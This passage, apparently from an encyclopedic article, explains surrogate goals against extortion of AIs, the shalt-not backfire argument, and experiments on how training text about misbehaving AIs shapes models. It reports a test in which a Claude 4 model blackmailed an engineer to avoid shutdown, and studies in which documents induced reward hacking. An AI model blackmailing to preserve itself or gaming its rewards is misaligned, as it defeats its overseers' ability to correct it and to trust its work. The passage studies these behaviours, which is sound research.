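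He sets four requirements. The surrogate goal must not interfere with the agent's other goals, because preventing spheres takes time away from them. The sphere is already rare, but he would make it rarer by adding a particular temperature or an irregular shape. The dormant version, which counts only when someone makes a threat, needs a reliable way to recognise threats. This is difficult because threats resemble trades. In both, one side pays the other to do something that leaves them both better off than if the deal fails. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes the two by a default, roughly what each side would do if it simply pursued its own interests. A shopkeeper who keeps the goods until you pay is following the default, but Alice is not, because she would never otherwise press the button. The test gives odd results in some cases. For example, a law that punishes people for failing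 to help in an emergency technically counts as extortion.

The surrogate goal must also be independent of the original one. If the target's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a single death threat would put both goals at risk, and the target would be no safer than before.

The third requirement is that the threatener believes the surrogate goal is real. A threatener who thinks it is a ruse will threaten the original goal, and the target will react as it would have before, so the attempt fails without doing harm. But a target that really has come to dread the sphere would prefer to keep this secret, because revealing it invites threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the surrogate goal into an AI from the start. He hopes that a threatener might one day check an AI's goals by running a faithful simulation of it. Without some such method, it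 is hard to believe in a surrogate goal that never affects the agent's behaviour.

Finally, threats against the surrogate goal should be about as attractive as threats against the original. If they are less attractive, threateners lose by the change and may punish the target for making it. The punishment would fall on the original goal, because nothing else could deter an agent that hasn't yet adopted the new one. If they are more attractive, the target invites more extortion. The balance is hard to maintain, because a breakthrough in mining might make platinum spheres cheap, or industry might use up the platinum. Baumann suggests a rule that adapts the surrogate goal to circumstances, so that it stays about as easy to threaten as the original.

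Surrogate goals are also harder to use when other people share the original goal. If someone's relatives want that person to live, a death threat puts pressure on the whole family. If each family member adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat against one surrogate puts pressure on only one person, so the threatener may go back to the death threat. The relatives would have to coordinate their surrogate goals, and Baumann doesn't know how they would, because the choice is so arbitrary.

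### When the threatener knows more than the target

To make the two kinds of threat equally attractive, the target has to know what each would cost the threatener. Usually the threatener knows this better, for instance because she knows which allies would desert her. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models the problem, first without a surrogate goal. The target can give in, which transfers an amount R to the threatener, or refuse. After a refusal, the threatener may carry out the threat, which costs the target T and gives her θ. Only she knows θ, which is negative if following through costs her more than she gains in reputation. She follows through if θ is at least zero, so the target should give in if

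R < P(θ ≥ 0) × T

where P stands for probability. With Alice's demand of $1,000 and Bob's loss of $10,000, this gives the 10% threshold again.

The surrogate goal adds a second possible target for the threat. The threatener gets θ_O if she carries out a threat against the original goal and θ_S if she carries out one against the surrogate goal, which costs the target nothing by its original values. Baumann assumes that she fully believes in the surrogate goal, so she threatens it whenever θ_S is greater than θ_O. If p is the probability that she carries out her threat, the target's average gain is

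p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O)

But a threatener who can carry out her threat more cheaply is in a stronger position and can demand more. Baumann estimates the effect with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for how two parties divide a gain. It sets the payment at α(T − C)/2, where C is the threatener's cost of following through and α, between 0 and 1, is the credibility of the threat. Each dollar that the surrogate goal takes off her cost therefore raises the payment by α/2 dollars, and the target's average loss is

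α × E[(θ_S − θ_O)⁺] / 2

Here E[(θ_S − θ_O)⁺] is the average amount by which θ_S exceeds θ_O, counting cases where it doesn't as zero.

In Baumann's example, θ_O and θ_S follow bell curves with averages of 0 and μ, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. So μ measures how much more the surrogate goal favors the threatener. The table gives the results of his formulas for four values of μ, with α = 1.

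| μ | Chance that she threatens the surrogate goal | Average bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 2.00 |

A surrogate goal that is neutral on average deflects only half of the threats, and the target has to concede more to deflect the rest. How much it should concede depends on the harm. If p is 0.1 and T is 10, the best value of μ is about 0.2, which deflects 56% of threats. If T is 1,000, the best value is about 4. The concession is therefore easiest to justify for the outcomes that matter most to hyperexistential separation, where T is very large. But the model applies only once someone is making a threat, and leaves out the additional people who would try extortion if it were more rewarding.

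If the threatener is uncertain, the surrogate goal may have to be more vulnerable still before she will target it. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, considers a threatener who knows exactly how vulnerable the target is through its original goal but can only estimate this for the surrogate goal. In one of his examples, she would suffer badly if the target turned out to be nearly invulnerable and would gain little from extra vulnerability. She will choose the surrogate goal only if its median vulnerability is more than e^(s²/2) times the original's, where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of her estimate. This factor is about 1.6 if s is 1 and 7.4 if s is 2. Baumann says it isn't clear that real threateners would behave this way.

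### Whether the target would keep its side of the bargain

Game theorists have generalised surrogate goals as safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define one as a change to the players' strategies that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. They construct such changes through renegotiation. Each player relies on a program, and the programs first work out what would happen by default. If that result is wasteful and both programs allow renegotiation, they replace it with one that is better for someone and worse for nobody. For example, if Bob's program would refuse and Alice's would then press the button, the programs could agree that she burns $500 instead. Alice would end with $9,500 either way, but Bob would keep his $10,000.

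The guarantee compares results for the same starting strategies, but critics object that people would change their strategies once they knew harmless threats had replaced harmful ones. The table shows Alice's and Bob's gains and losses when Alice commits to one of the two threats.

| | Bob's agent pays | Bob's agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens to press the button | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 |
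| Alice threatens to burn $500 | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice −$500, Bob $0 |

If Alice threatens to burn money, Bob does best with an agent that refuses. If she expects him to use such an agent, she has a reason to go back to threatening with the button. If Bob has already told his agent to refuse by the time she does, he loses everything, which the surrogate goal was supposed to prevent. This can happen without anyone planning it, because when most threats are harmless, owners whose agents happen to be stubborn do better, and stubborn agents spread.

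Defenders reply that the commitment must also cover this temptation. The agent should work out how it would respond to the button and respond to the threat to burn money in the same way, and its owner should not be able to revise the answer. Alice should make the harmless threat only to agents with this commitment and keep the button for everyone else, which gives owners a reason to adopt the commitment. Critics object that Alice would have to know what Bob's agent would have done in a world where nobody had thought of surrogate goals, and it's hard to see how she could check. They find the commitment more realistic for a single very powerful AI that settles its own policy than for a market in which owners keep replacing their agents. The objection therefore limits where surrogate goals would work, and it is weakest in the kind of case Yudkowsky describes.

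### Language models and burning money

In the April 2026 experiment, Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can take a harmless threat as seriously as a real one. They knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals. GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios, which people then checked and corrected. In one, a restaurant owner has declined to pay a fraudulent company for a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

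The researchers asked each model 20 times per scenario whether the target should give in. They wanted the model to give in to threats to burn money as often as it had originally given in to ordinary threats. In early trials, some models never gave in, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote long instructions on which threats deserve a response, so the baseline rate of giving in partly reflects those instructions.

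They compared four methods.

- Prompting: the model gets an explanation of surrogate goals, an instruction to adopt one, and examples of which threats count.
- Fine-tuning: the researchers train the model further on example answers. In the version that worked best, they paired each threat to burn money with answers that the same model had given to the matching ordinary threat.
- Three-step scaffolding: software has the model detect, translate and answer the threat in separate conversations.
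- Three-step scaffolding with a trained translator: the same, but with a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

For the main fine-tuning tests, they trained GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. They also tested the other methods on more capable models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. To check for side effects when nobody was making a threat, they measured how much each method changed the model's choices in 1,216 further scenarios.

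| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Approximate change when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 percentage points if the model reasons step by step, over 10 if it doesn't |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 percentage points |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |

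Training the translator also gave better results than prompting alone. Scaffolding did not give good results with GPT-3.5, because the model refused to translate so many threats that the researchers had answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

Prompting also had the worst side effects. It made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on standard ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. The similarly capable GPT-4 had no such drop, but it became far more likely to refuse when asked whether it agreed with various statements. Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on ability scores. The researchers favour scaffolding because it matches the ordinary responses almost as well as fine-tuning and changes other behaviour less.

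One reason given for using separate conversations resembles the critics' objection. If the conversation shows that the threat is only to burn money, the model may be less inclined to give in, because refusing won't hurt the user. In the three-step method, the model decides in a conversation that contains only the translated threat, so if the first two steps work perfectly, it will respond as it would to a real threat to hurt the user.

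This shows that builders can give a model the required response to threats without changing its general behaviour much. It doesn't show that a surrogate goal would deflect any threats, because the scenarios assigned the threat instead of letting a threatener choose it. The model replied to a written story, with no real money at stake. Alice would also have to trust that the scaffolding was running and that Bob wouldn't switch it off after she had committed herself.

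The researchers also aimed for an agent that cares equally about both threats, which gives Alice no reason to prefer the harmless one. They mention that one could make the agent somewhat less willing to give in to ordinary threats. But then, if a threatener overlooked the surrogate goal, the agent would handle real threats differently from how its owner would want.

The scenarios were also simple, with one threatener and one target who could only give in or refuse. The researchers point out that real targets have other options. David might answer the rumours with advertisements of his own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A real threat might also involve a third party whom burning money would not affect.

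The models had no way to rewrite their own goals, so the experiment doesn't test Yudkowsky's objection that an AI would delete its decoy. With scaffolding, the surrogate goal is in the surrounding software, so the AI has hardly anything to delete from its own goals. An AI that could modify itself might remove the software, but it would have less reason to, since it wouldn't be averse to the burning of money. But the translation step has to state what the threatener would otherwise have done. For an AI that pursues V, that could mean describing the worst outcome under V so that the AI can respond to it.

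## Does describing the worst outcome create the danger?

A reversed objective leads an AI to the worst outcome only if the objective identifies that outcome. Likewise, an extortionist can threaten an AI with the worst outcome only if the AI would give something up to prevent it. Yudkowsky treats both dangers as cases of "shalt-not backfire", in which identifying a bad outcome to a system brings the system closer to producing it. He gives no separate argument for this idea, but his examples suggest one with four claims.

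1. An objective can penalise an outcome only if something in the objective identifies that outcome.
2. Whatever identifies the outcome so that an AI can avoid it also lets an AI find it.
3. If the AI's goals depend on that description, one small fault can turn avoidance into pursuit.
4. Without the description, the same fault leads to something less bad.

In the running example, V is f − 10t, or flourishing minus ten times torment. Builders who want the AI to avoid torment must give it a way to measure t for every plan it considers, and a reversed AI can use the same measure to find the plan with the most torment. The happiness-only objective, f, does not measure torment.

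But an objective can discourage torment without singling it out. A penalty on every large change to the world would cover torment along with many other things, and an AI with that penalty reversed would seek large changes of any kind. The argument therefore applies to objectives that explicitly rank the worst outcomes last.

Recognising an outcome is different from knowing how to cause it. A smoke alarm detects smoke but contains no instructions for starting a fire. However, a robot that tried different actions and repeated those that set off the alarm would soon learn to start fires. A description of the worst outcome becomes dangerous when a capable planner can search for ways to bring it about, and Yudkowsky has this kind of AI in mind.

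### Learning what people want

The reader who gave the cheeseburger example on Arbital doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning, "in equal supply", what they disvalue, because value is mostly relative. They asked whether Yudkowsky wanted a learner that never produces this information or one that isn't allowed to store it, or whether the problem was still open.

The objection is correct about the outcomes a learner compares, but these may be nowhere near the worst possible. If an AI learns only that people prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla and vanilla to none, reversing its objective makes it withhold ice cream. That is the worst outcome in its comparisons, which don't include torture.

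The learner may extend that scale by itself, however. Suppose people will pay $1 to avoid a headache of strength 1, $2 to avoid one of strength 2 and $3 to avoid one of strength 3. A learner that fits a straight line to these choices will conclude that people would pay another dollar to avoid each additional unit of strength. If its objective is then reversed, it will make headaches as strong as it can, although nobody told it about one stronger than 3. A learner that treated every headache above 3 as equal to 3 would have no reason to go past 3 if its objective were reversed, but with its intended objective it would also do nothing to keep a headache of strength 3 from reaching strength 30.

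The AI's knowledge of the worst outcomes therefore depends on how it generalises as well as on what people show it. Yudkowsky accepts the objection for the most general kind of learning. If an AI's goal is to learn all human values, he writes, it contains all the information needed to find the minimum of V, so he would not give that goal to an early Task AGI. He thinks learning from human-labelled examples might avoid the problem if the labels don't distinguish between death and anything worse. Even then, he warns, a small error might identify V in a "goal-valent way", which seems to mean in a form that can work as a goal.

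### What an AI knows and what its goals refer to

Leaving the worst outcomes out of an AI's objective may seem pointless if the AI will learn about them anyway. An AI able to run a company or design medicines will understand what hurts people, even if no one explains it. Tomasik similarly writes in his essay on Reducing Suffering that an AGI would surely come to understand what people meant it to do, and that the question is whether it would care.

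A paperclip maximiser may understand human pain perfectly and still have no interest in causing or preventing it. If the sign of its objective flips, it will try to get rid of paperclips, and its knowledge of pain will affect only how it deals with people who get in its way.

| The AI's goal | Does it know what people dread? | What it seeks after a sign flip |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise V, written out in full | Yes, from the goal itself | The worst outcome under V |
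| Do what people would most want | Yes, from general knowledge | What people would least want |
| Make paperclips | Yes, from general knowledge | A universe without paperclips |
| Make paperclips | No | A universe without paperclips |

The two paperclip AIs have the same goal after the flip, although only one knows what people dread. The AI that does what people would most want has a one-line goal that doesn't mention pain or death. But that goal refers to the AI's knowledge of people, so reversing it is as bad as reversing V. Moving the description from an AI's goals to its general knowledge therefore doesn't make the AI safer if its goals still depend on that description.

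A narrower form of Yudkowsky's argument still holds. An AI whose goals depend on a description good enough to find the worst outcome is one fault away from pursuing it, whether the builders wrote the description or the AI worked it out. If the AI has the description but its goals don't depend on it, at least two things have to go wrong: its goals have to start referring to the description, and with the wrong sign.

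Operators might bring an AI close to the worst outcome through deliberate changes. If they are happy with an AI that paints cars, they may ask it to run a household and then tell it to do whatever the family would want. Each request seems like a reasonable improvement, but the last one leaves the AI a single fault away from the worst outcome.

### Tomasik's break-even point

If describing suffering in an AI's goals can backfire, builders need to know whether the protection is worth the risk. By Tomasik's rough calculation, opposition to suffering does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. This condition can be written as an inequality.

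Let M be the most suffering that is physically possible, d the share of M that would occur by default, and p the chance that an AI that opposes suffering has its sign reversed. Without the opposition, the expected suffering is d × M. With it, the expected suffering is at least p × M, even if the AI prevents all suffering whenever its sign is right. Adding the opposition therefore makes things worse if

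p × M > d × M, which simplifies to p > d.

Tomasik sets d at 10^-6, and this gives his threshold. His version assumes that a working AI prevents all the default suffering and that a reversed one reaches the physical maximum. Suppose instead that the working AI prevents a share r of the default suffering and the reversed AI reaches a share m of the maximum. As long as d is much smaller than m, the threshold is then approximately

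p > r × d / m

The table varies one assumption at a time and then combines two of the changes. All the numbers after the first row are invented.

| Assumption | Opposition does more harm than good if a reversal is likelier than |
|---|---|
| Tomasik's values: d = 10^-6, r = 1, m = 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The working AI prevents only a tenth of the default suffering | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| The reversed AI reaches only 1% of the maximum | 1 in 10,000 |
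| An AI without the opposition causes 0.1% of the maximum | 1 in 1,000 |
| The reversed AI reaches only 1%, and an AI without the opposition causes 0.1% | 1 in 10 |

The threshold ranges over six orders of magnitude, and nobody has measured d, r or m. Some 2020 estimates of the probability of a catastrophic bug were above Tomasik's one in a million and others were below it, so they don't settle the question either.

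Tomasik gives a reason d may be much higher than he assumed. An AI indifferent to suffering could cause it as a by-product, for example by simulating people or animals in unbearable pain to help with some calculation. If d already includes this suffering, opposing suffering protects against much more than the default millionth.

Even a small chance of a lot of by-product suffering matters, because d is an expected value. If there is a 1% chance that an indifferent AI would cause 1% of the maximum, this alone makes d at least 10^-4, a hundred times Tomasik's figure.

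The calculation also compares an AI that opposes suffering with one whose goals leave suffering out, so its break-even point matters mainly for choosing between those two. An AI that values happiness and opposes suffering already ranks a universe of torment last, as Tomasik points out about classical utilitarianism. Giving suffering more weight in that AI's goals would add little or no risk from a reversal, because the reversed AI would aim for the same worst outcome either way.

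### Harm without a minus sign

A goal that refers to suffering can also go wrong without a reversal. In one of Tomasik's examples, Anthony, an animal advocate, persuades Briana to care about animals. She notices how much misery there is in the wild and campaigns to reduce wild habitats, which she considers the best remedy. Anthony is horrified. By his values, this is worse than if Briana had spent her time collecting stamps.

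Tomasik also gives a real example, the Buddhist practice of releasing captive animals as an act of mercy. Some organisations have ordered birds in bulk to release, and hunters have waited nearby to recapture them. This resembles extortion more than a sign flip, since the hunters profit from what other people will pay to end the birds' captivity. Tomasik presumes that concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes, but he doubts that the same must hold for a very powerful AI.

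In Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds scenario, the AI is wrong about which minds are happy. A wider moral view can make this outcome worse, even though the AI's objective has the right sign. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so the AI could perhaps simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. If we count a cow's suffering as a tenth of a human's, the 28 cows suffer 2.8 times as much as the human would. People who had persuaded the builders to include cows would have made this failure worse by their own standards. Tomasik calls the neuron count a crude illustration, and the computing power needed to simulate a brain may depend on something else.

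### More alignment research and more near misses

Tomasik draws a similar conclusion about alignment research as a whole, suggesting that the risk of a near miss is highest somewhere between no research and perfect research. With no research, an AI's goals have nothing to do with human values, so a near miss can't happen. With perfect research, the AI's goals match human values completely. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, which describes how a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0%, probably none at 100%, and the most somewhere in between.

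A small model shows how this could work. Suppose a good outcome requires builders to get human values into the AI's goals and then get everything else right. Research gives each step the same chance of success, x, independently of the other. A near miss, in which the values get in but something else goes wrong, has probability x(1 − x). This is zero when x is 0 or 1 and peaks at 25% when x is one half.

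If a good outcome scores 1, a complete failure 0 and a near miss −10, the expected score is x² − 10x(1 − x). It falls until x is about 0.45 and doesn't return to zero until x is about 0.91, so on these numbers moderately successful research is worse than none.

The result depends on giving complete failures a score of 0. If they also score −10, because an indifferent AI causes that much suffering as a by-product, the expected score becomes 11x² − 10, which rises as x improves. Tomasik likewise notes that his own curve shows only the risk from near misses, not from other sources of suffering. He adds that a near-miss AI might misunderstand sentience and create far fewer feeling minds than a well-aligned one would, and therefore perhaps less suffering.

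Nobody knows where current research lies on the curve, or whether the curve has a single peak. Tomasik thinks people who worry about near misses can probably achieve more by studying how to avoid them, including through hyperexistential separation, than by trying to raise or lower the total amount of alignment research.

### Training text about AIs that misbehave

The distinction between an AI's goals and its knowledge is clear in a thought experiment but less clear in a language model. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which is called pretraining, and then learns to act as an assistant in post-training. Nobody writes down its goals separately, so descriptions of bad behaviour in its training data might affect how it acts as well as what it knows.

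In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner raised the possibility that, after reading many stories and papers about AIs turning against people, a model will learn that this is how AIs behave. He asked for experiments to measure the effect. In Transformer's article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he says the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

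In the largest controlled test so far, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) and learned from about 550 billion tokens (word fragments).

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to filter out documents about AI. The list flagged about 9% of the pretraining text, which they replaced with other documents. They also used language models to write millions of documents about AIs in risky situations, with the AI taking the harmful action in one set and the good action in the other. The generated documents made up about 1% of the training text for the models that received them.

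The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. For example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the AI's developers or secretly loyal to the AI itself. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The researchers used the other 1,503, drawn from textbooks, to test whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents had not described.

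| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions | Bad choices after post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

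The last column gives the results when the researchers also instructed the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Bad examples had a much larger effect when models received them at the end, even though those models received far fewer in total.

These results support part of the shalt-not argument. Removing text about AI lowered the share of bad choices, and adding bad examples late in training raised it a great deal. The evidence from spreading bad examples throughout training is weaker. The share rose from 45% to 51%, but both figures are close to the 50% expected from random choice, and the increase disappeared on the textbook questions.

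But Tice and colleagues say that their most successful documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then rejects it. A model trained on these documents made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 31% for a model whose training text had been filtered to remove almost everything about AI. If naming a bad action to a model were dangerous in itself, these documents should have made things worse. The important difference seems to be whether the AI in the text takes the bad action or refuses it. The researchers suggest that the filtered model was trained on no examples of such situations and had likely not learned what made an action harmful.

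Unexpectedly, the model that had seen bad examples throughout training made fewer bad choices after identical post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, 21% compared with 34%. The researchers suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train out of it. But they are unsure, and note that bad examples added late left the models worse even after post-training.

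The researchers trained one model for each condition, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. The models are small, and choosing between two written answers is much easier than carrying out a plan. General ability fell by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points in the models with good examples.

### How far this evidence reaches

Like other language models, these have no explicit V to reverse. The documents described deception and power-seeking, not the worst outcomes under V, and the experiment changed what a model expects an AI to do. We can therefore learn little from the results about how an explicit objective would behave after a sign flip. They do suggest that a model can pick up a tendency from a description of it without any malfunction, which we would not expect if knowledge and goals were cleanly separate.

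Other researchers have found that training a model on a narrow kind of unsafe data can make it misbehave in many unrelated situations. In a separate test that came closer to the question of a later fault, Tice and colleagues found that good examples in pretraining did not protect a model from this. Good behaviour learned from text about refusing harmful actions may therefore give little protection if later training goes wrong. The result doesn't show whether such text makes the misbehaviour worse, which is what shalt-not backfire would predict.

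An earlier experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found both a benefit and a small backfire. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of a request. They had a language model write two sets of documents, one in which Claude often hacks its rewards and one in which it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour without giving examples of it. The researchers then trained existing models further on one set or the other.

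In the largest model of one series, documents about a Claude that cheats raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and documents about a Claude that never cheats lowered it to 3.5%. But the second set, which was meant to discourage cheating, also made the model reason more often about how to maximise its reward, in 2.2% of its private notes, up from 0.5%. The researchers think this happened because some documents described following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward.

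A written prohibition can also backfire more directly. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic got better results by telling a model during training that reward hacking was allowed than by strictly forbidding it. This result concerns how a model interprets its training, and the instruction did not reverse any objective.

### Whether later training washes it out

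The AI Futures Project has a stake in this question because it published *AI 2027*, a scenario about AIs that escape human control. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to the claim that such scenarios could cause the behaviour they describe. It argues that post-training influences a model much more than the stories it has read. For example, Claude seems interested in animal rights, though most fictional robots are not, and the paper connects this to the interests of the company that trained it. The project's members also expect post-training to use a growing share of the computing power.

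Hu and colleagues' results partly support them. After realistic post-training, the most serious effects of the documents disappeared or nearly disappeared, including attempts to tamper with the tests that grade a program. Smaller effects remained after some kinds of post-training. In another test, the researchers first trained models to be helpful, which left very little reasoning about rewards, and then put them in a simple environment that encouraged cheating. Models trained on the documents about a cheating Claude returned to reasoning about rewards much more than the others. Post-training may therefore hide an effect that reappears when conditions change.

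One reader of the AI Futures essay raised a similar objection, arguing that a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining data when a situation is unlike anything in post-training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think this happened with Claude 4. In a test with a fictional scenario, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of its safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, while the test had it use tools and act on its own. They believe the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and drew on expectations about AIs that it probably learned from science fiction.

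Kutasov and colleagues found that a version of Claude 4 behaved worse when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. These results support the idea that expectations learned from text affect behaviour, but the researchers did not trace the original behaviour to particular stories.

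Researchers trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a temptation much like the one in their tests and did not give in. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the AI's ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%. Describing the temptation did not increase misbehaviour in either case.

### Filtering the text instead of keeping quiet

A comment on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* distinguishes three possibilities. Training on unfiltered human text might rarely make an AI dangerous, in which case writing about dangerous AIs did no harm. Such training might be dangerous in general, in which case people need to discuss the problem to know that they should filter the text. Or it might be safe except for the text about dangerous AIs, and writing that text was a mistake only in this case.

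AI Futures Project also prefers filtering training data to staying silent. Its members argue that one more scenario hardly matters among all the existing stories, and that AI companies could leave texts about misaligned AIs out of the training data if those texts turn out to be harmful. Developers who want to use hyperexistential separation could likewise discuss the worst outcomes openly and keep those discussions out of the AI's training data. But a capable AI may work out the omitted ideas from everything else it reads.

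Experiments on filtering give mixed results. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts which training examples will make a model misbehave and removes them before training. On UltraChat, an existing set of post-training data, this added less misbehaviour on a multiple-choice test than no filtering or random removal of half the data for all four models. It also added less than a standard filter for three of the models and tied with it on the fourth.

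*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) shows that a tendency can survive the removal of its most obvious signs from the training data. The researchers trained models on artificial records of AI agents using tools, written by a model prompted to include harmful actions. Removing those actions from the records did not stop the trained models from misbehaving. The researchers suspect that the tendency is spread through the records, perhaps in the choice of words and tools or in the order of the steps, but they have not shown which.

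## Leaving the worst outcomes out of the objective

For a first advanced AI, Yudkowsky prefers a simpler remedy than a decoy term. Its builders would make a Task AGI and never try to give it complete human values, especially not the part of V that ranks some outcomes below death. If its objective were reversed, the AI would then have no such outcome to aim for.

Yudkowsky also considers an AI that loses part of its objective before the sign flips. In the running example, if one error deletes f from f − 10t and another reverses what remains, the AI maximises 10t and produces only torment. He claims that no such combination would make his Task AGI pursue anything worse than paperclips.

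The AI still needs a reason not to cause disasters while it works. Yudkowsky suggests two ways to provide one without describing the worst disasters. The AI can avoid all effects its operators haven't approved, and it can learn from labels that don't distinguish death from worse outcomes.

### Avoiding effects that nobody approved

Arbital's *Low impact* illustrates its aim with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks keep filling a cauldron that is already full. Yudkowsky's Task AGI would avoid impacts of every kind except those its operators approve. For a cancer cure, they might approve that patients feel healthier and that more people are alive and using resources. The AI would avoid torturing people for the same reason that it avoids levelling a mountain, so its builders wouldn't have to name either in its objective. If they instead gave it a list of effects to avoid,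 every entry would take human judgement, and the AI may later become able to cause effects that nobody thought to include.

One way to write such an objective is

score = T − c × E[d]

Here T is 1 if the AI completes its task and 0 if it doesn't. The distance d measures how far the outcome is from what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, for instance by how far atoms have moved. E[d] is the expected value of d, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that painting a car by hand gives a distance of 2, painting it with self-replicating machines gives 1,000, and c is 0.01. The plans score 0.98 and −9, so the AI paints by hand.

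If a fault reverses the whole score, the AI maximises −T + c × E[d] and changes the world as much as it can, which would almost certainly kill everyone. But it scores no higher for torment than for any other rearrangement that moves the same matter equally far, so the result is an ordinary catastrophe. Yudkowsky accepts this because he thinks no powerful AI can be far from ordinary catastrophe.

Arbital describes many ways for a distance measure to go wrong. For example, weather is chaotic, so almost any action eventually changes all of it. If every plan therefore receives the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer affects the AI's choice. This fault might not show in training, when the AI's model of the world is still simple and its actions seem to leave most of the world unchanged.

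The measure also penalises good changes. An AI that cured cancer might kill enough people to bring the death rate back to where it would have been. An AI that relieved people's pain might restore it, since a world without the pain is further from the baseline. Builders could exempt everything that follows from completing the task, but this would also exempt pink paint that replicates until it covers the planet. If they exempt only the consequences people would welcome, they need an account of what people welcome, which the design was supposed to avoid.

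Relying on operators' approval also creates a weakness, because an AI that plans across several tasks might try to influence its operators into approving more, or look for effects they would approve by mistake. Arbital suggests a more modest use for the measure, in which the AI gives its operators a list of every large effect of a plan, sorted by size. The operators would judge these effects, so the AI would need no scale of good and bad.

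Turner's *Worrying about the Vase* (2018) proposes a related design, which penalises changes to objects unless they are on a list of permitted changes. For example, an AI building a house for a homeless family should not tear down the neighbours' houses for materials, but it should be free to improve the family's fortunes, which is also a large effect. The list could forbid the first and allow the second without a general theory of side effects. Turner concedes that the list may be incomplete, that the AI's categories may be too coarse, and that the permitted plans may not be the best ones.

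### One label for death and everything worse

Yudkowsky's other suggestion is for an AI that learns from examples labelled by people. The labellers would mark death and everything worse simply as "bad", to be avoided. They would give bad fates better than death a different label, which tells the AI to notice them and describe them to its operators.

The table gives approved states a score of 1 and all "bad" states a score of 0, for each unit of resources.

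| Outcome | V | Single-label objective | Single-label objective, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing (approved) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torment | −10 | 0 | 0 |

An AI that maximises −V gains 10 points for each unit it moves from extinction to torment. With the single label it gains nothing.

Giving extinction the same label as the worst outcomes makes a reversed objective less harmful on average. In the earlier example with 1,000 ways to arrange a unit of resources, the vague objective gave the ten bad arrangements the same score, below that of the 989 worthless ones, and reversing it led to an average value of −550. If the 989 have the same label as the ten, the reversed AI chooses among all 999, and the average is about −5.5.

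The label also protects against extortion. The earlier extortionist, who threatened to turn 20 units into torment, could take 200 points from an AI with V but none from an AI with the single label, which scores those units 0 either way.

If extinction and torment score the same, the AI's choice depends on whatever else affects its plans. One reason for a reversed AI to choose extinction is that living people might escape and bring about an approved state, which it tries to prevent. If the chance of that is 1%, torment scores −0.01 and extinction scores 0, so the AI kills everyone. But if suffering minds were useful to it for some other purpose, it would use them, and the label would give it no reason to stop.

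A classifier, which is a program that sorts examples into classes, may also learn distinctions that the labellers left out. Many classifiers add up evidence into a score z and then turn it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the labellers call both painless extinction and endless torment "bad", but extinction gets a score of 3 and torment gets 6, because torment has more of the features that appeared in "bad" examples. Their probabilities of being bad are 95% and 99.8%, so the classifier labels both correctly. But a reversed AI that maximises the score prefers torment, and if more pain adds more evidence, it will look for the greatest pain possible.

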